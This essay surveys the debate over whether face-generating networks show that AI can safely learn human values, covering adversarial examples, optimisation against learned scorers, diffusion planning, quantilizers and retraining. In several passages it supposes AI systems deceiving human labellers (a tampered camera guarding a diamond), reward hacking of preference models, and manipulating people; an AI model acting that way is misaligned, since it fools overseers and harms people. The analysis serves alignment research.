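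Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a harder test: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A network passes only if the image it rates as most face-like looks human, so generating ordinary faces isn't enough.

### Which image is the most face-like?

One commenter took "the most face-like image" to mean the generator's most probable output. In StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN, the input density is highest when all the inputs are zero, and that setting produced a normal face. But the most probable output isn't necessarily the best. Another commenter pointed out that a language model's most probable essay is a single word, or one word repeated if the calculation corrects for length. Finding a very good essay requires a reliable way to recognise quality.

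On the more common reading, Soares meant the image that gets the highest score from a classifier or a GAN's discriminator. An earlier commenter had proposed the same test with cats, suggesting that adversarial examples might be a poor guide to AI risk. An attacker has to look for them, whereas a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal pushes that goal to an extreme without trying to fool anyone. If only deliberate attacks find the bad cases, the image that a classifier rates most cat-like should look like a cat, and by analogy the world that an AI system rates best should be a good one. The commenter then quoted *Feature Visualization* on the noise that such optimisation produces, as a possible answer to this argument.

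Later experiments on standard classifiers and CLIP support the same conclusion. Optimising images from random pixels produced noise even though nobody was trying to fool the network, so adversarial images can arise without an attacker for these scorers.

Strictly speaking, nobody has seen a classifier's most cat-like image. Researchers stop optimising an image once its cat probability passes a threshold. A vast number of images pass that threshold, and the starting image affects which one the search finds. This matters little for an argument about AI systems, because a real system would also act on whatever its search found.

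The result also depends on the scorer. Robust classifiers can produce recognisable objects from a suitable starting image, and Yin and colleagues' classifier produces good pictures by plain gradient ascent. A scorer can therefore come close to passing Soares's test, but theirs had to be trained on images made by gradient ascent on its own score.

(Asking a chatbot for the most cat-like picture possible is a different test. The chatbot returns an ordinary cat because its image generator treats the request as a caption and draws something that fits.)

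*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial examples matter even if no one ever attacks a network or optimises an image against it, because people may misunderstand what they have built. They may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues makes the set look somewhat less alien, since it shows that networks rely partly on patterns found in real photographs. But people can't see those patterns, so they still can't easily predict which images the network will accept.

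### Small errors under a strong search

Critics of the face analogy argue that a face generator only has to produce typical faces, whereas a goal has to rank possible outcomes so that a system can search for the best one. That search can find errors that typical cases never reveal.

Some errors are harmless even then. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the value that a system has learned, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is truly the best outcome and s′ is the one that the system prefers, then

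U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

so optimising the learned values loses at most 2ε. Critics accept this, but they expect learned values to be almost exactly right in familiar cases and badly wrong in a few others.

Suppose there are a million possible outcomes with true values between 0 and 10. The learned values are correct for all but one outcome, which is worth 0 but gets a value of 20. The average error is only 0.00002. A system that picks outcomes at random, as a generator does, picks the bad one once in a million tries, while a system that picks the outcome with the highest learned value picks it every time.

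This example also shows why a single distance d can mislead. In a recorded conversation about the face analogy, one speaker suggested measuring d by what a person would lose if someone else's values were optimised instead:

d = U(s*) − U(s′)

In the example, d is 10 if the best outcome is worth 10, even though the average error is tiny. Both speakers expected d to be very large even between two people. That partly supports Grace's argument that an AI system whose values fall within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. But it also means that a good match on everyday examples is weak evidence of what happens under strong optimisation.

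Image classifiers have the harmful kind of error. They label nearly all test photographs correctly, but gradient ascent can turn almost any starting image into one they confidently mislabel. This is good evidence that a network can learn a concept well enough for ordinary use but not well enough for its score to be a reliable target for optimisation.

One defender of the analogy replied that it never required a scorer that withstands attack. On this reading, the analogy means only that learned models don't leave out anything important, and it isn't obvious that alignment needs more than that. This is a fair reading of the passage about noses, but whether such a model is safe to use depends on how strongly the rest of the system optimises against it.

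### Planning by diffusion

Other defenders objected that nobody makes faces by maximising a face score. A diffusion model combines a generator with something that recognises the subject, and an AI system could plan in the same way. Write τ for a plan, meaning a sequence of actions and the situations they lead to. A diffusion planner samples from

p(τ | good) ∝ p(τ) · p(good | τ)

The first factor comes from a denoiser trained on recorded behaviour or on runs of a simulated world, and the second from a scorer that rates outcomes. This applies Bayes' rule as in classifier guidance, but to plans instead of images. If the target stays fixed, extra computation makes the samples more accurate without pushing them towards the highest score.

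On this view, a distorted face corresponds to a plan that can't work, which simply fails. A realistic plan whose bad outcome the scorer was too weak to recognise is more dangerous. In pictures, this would be like asking for a happy person and getting a lifelike image of a corpse.

Image experiments have found failures of this kind. When DiG-IN searched for images that CLIP would confidently call a waffle iron, it found realistic images of waffles. But using a generator doesn't rule out the other kind of failure. Critics pointed out that classifier guidance pushes images towards a higher score, and only the generator's prior limits this. A defender acknowledged that giving the scorer more weight in a diffusion planner produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. The same happens with images when guidance is too strong.

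The objection that nobody makes images by maximising a score has also weakened since 2022. Researchers now train generators to score well on preference models and search for starting noise that yields higher rewards, and both methods can lead to reward hacking. An unrealistic plan can also do harm, because a system might carry out part of it before the plan fails.

Defenders were also encouraged that networks could recognise images very accurately years before networks could draw realistic ones, so judging a plan may be easier than making one. However, those early recognisers were accurate on ordinary photographs and could still label static as a familiar object. Their record is encouraging only if a planner doesn't search for such mistakes.

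### Plans without precedent

A prior keeps images realistic by favouring what is typical. Critics say this works for faces because a good face is also a typical one, whereas the best plan may be unlike anything people have done before. One critic made the testable prediction that it would be very hard or impossible to get good faces that weren't nightmarish from a diffusion model trained on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then guided with a face classifier.

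Nobody seems to have published a test of this prediction, but the reward-tilted distribution suggests why it could be right. Suppose one in 10^12 of the model's images is a good face, and one in 10^9 is a pattern that the classifier mistakes for a face. If both get the same reward, tilting doesn't change their ratio, so there are 1,000 false faces for every real one, however large the guidance strength λ is. Real faces become more common than false ones only if the classifier scores them higher by more than ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ.

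Related experiments give mixed evidence. DOODL improved Stable Diffusion's pictures of rare birds only slightly, and Shin and colleagues accept that their noise search can't find good outputs that the frozen generator never produces. But the generator Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 had learned from normal photographs, and it could still draw objects with their quarters shuffled when a classifier rewarded such images.

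Shuffled objects consist of familiar parts, and a model trained without human faces might likewise assemble one from parts it had seen in statues or animals. The result of the proposed test would therefore depend on what else the researchers left out of the training data. Many new plans are also combinations of familiar steps, so a failure with faces wouldn't prove that a diffusion planner can't produce anything new.

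Defenders answered that the generator can learn from its own simulated plans and gradually propose things that no person has tried. When Guo and colleagues retrained a denoiser on its own guided samples, the reward reached its maximum but the samples left the region of the original data. The experiment didn't check the samples against reality, as a good simulator could, but it shows that retraining a generator to get new results can weaken the constraint that made it useful.

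### Quantilizers

A plan that people might well have thought of can still be disastrous. Critics raised this problem with quantilizers, a proposed type of agent that deliberately optimises less than it could. A quantilizer starts from a distribution p of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random, according to p, from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% instead of taking the best action.

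Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are ruled out. For any harmful action,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ p(harmful action) / q

If people would take a catastrophic action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000 times. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

The guarantee does not protect against harmful actions that are fairly common under p. One example is building a second AI system that maximises expected utility without limit. A person could try this, and it might rank very highly because the new system would do everything it could to achieve the goal. If p gives this action a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose it 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 could choose it every time.

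The same limit applies to images. A prior over realistic images makes rare mistakes harder to reach, but it would not stop CLIP from labelling a picture of a waffle as a waffle iron, because such a picture is ordinary.

### Retraining the scorer

Defenders say that assuming a fixed scorer misrepresents their position. In a GAN, the discriminator keeps learning as the generator improves, and developers could likewise keep retraining the scorer on the planner's latest plans. They could also test the system in a sealed simulation and spend much more time checking plans than carrying them out.

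A critic predicted that if a GAN's discriminator were frozen while its generator went on training, the generator would start to produce strange images. Many reinforcement learning systems have a similar structure, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network learns to rate them. Once the critic network stops receiving labels, the actor can learn actions that it overrates. Ban and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained an image generator on a fixed preference model.

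It is less clear whether continued retraining is enough. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues still found fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. Yin and colleagues succeeded by making new examples throughout training, which is good evidence for the defenders. But they always knew which images were bad because their method had produced them, and a planner might not have that advantage.

With plans, someone has to work out which ones are bad. Critics asked what would happen if perfect human labellers replaced the learned scorer. An AI system could still deceive the labellers by making a plan look successful when it wasn't. Even perfect labellers also couldn't always predict a plan's consequences.

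A standard illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond. If something interferes with the camera, the screen can keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. People who see only the screen will approve, and a scorer trained on their approval will reward a false picture of the diamond as highly as a true one. More labels of the same kind don't fix this. The face task doesn't have this problem, because an image only has to look like a face to people. Both speakers in the recorded conversation agreed that this difference was important.

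### What faces can't test

The consequences of a mistake also differ. One of the speakers guessed that a million images from the face website would include one or two very unrealistic ones. These harm nobody, and the developers can use them to improve the generator. If a single decision by an AI system could cause a catastrophe, an error rate of one in a million might be too high, and the developers might have no chance to learn from the error.

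Other commenters thought the analogy missed the main problem. They expected any very capable AI system to understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, but not necessarily to act on them. A defender of the analogy replied that in 2009 many people doubted that AI could learn such complicated concepts before it became dangerous. Face generators are evidence against that doubt, but they provide no evidence about whether a system that understands human values would adopt them as its goals.

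How much an AI system would need to optimise is also uncertain. Grace argues elsewhere in her essay that useful systems may not maximise anything. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It would reliably tidy the house without searching for strange new ways to do it. She also thinks buyers may prefer such systems if strong maximisers tend to cause harm.

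Critics answered that this works for tasks people already know how to do. If a system can reliably do something that all of humanity currently can't, it has to find new ways to do it, and many of those could involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

A more recent proposal is to use learned concepts to reject actions instead of ranking them. An honest agent of this kind would refuse to lie but wouldn't search for the most honest action, so it would be less likely to exploit errors in its concept of honesty. That risk can return if the agent also pursues a long-term goal, because it then has a reason to search for harmful actions that its rules fail to recognise. Adversarial attacks on images show how easily a deliberate search can find a classifier's errors, but not whether future AI systems will have a reason to search for them.
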